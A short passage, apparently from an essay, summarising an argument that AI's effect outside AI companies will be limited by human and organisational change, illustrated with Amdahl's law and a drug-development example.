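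Their stronger argument is about the world outside the AI companies, where they expect the pace to depend more on human and organizational change than on AI capability. This is Amdahl's law applied to a longer process. If a new drug takes ten years to reach patients and one of those years is work at a computer, making that work instantaneous would save only a year.
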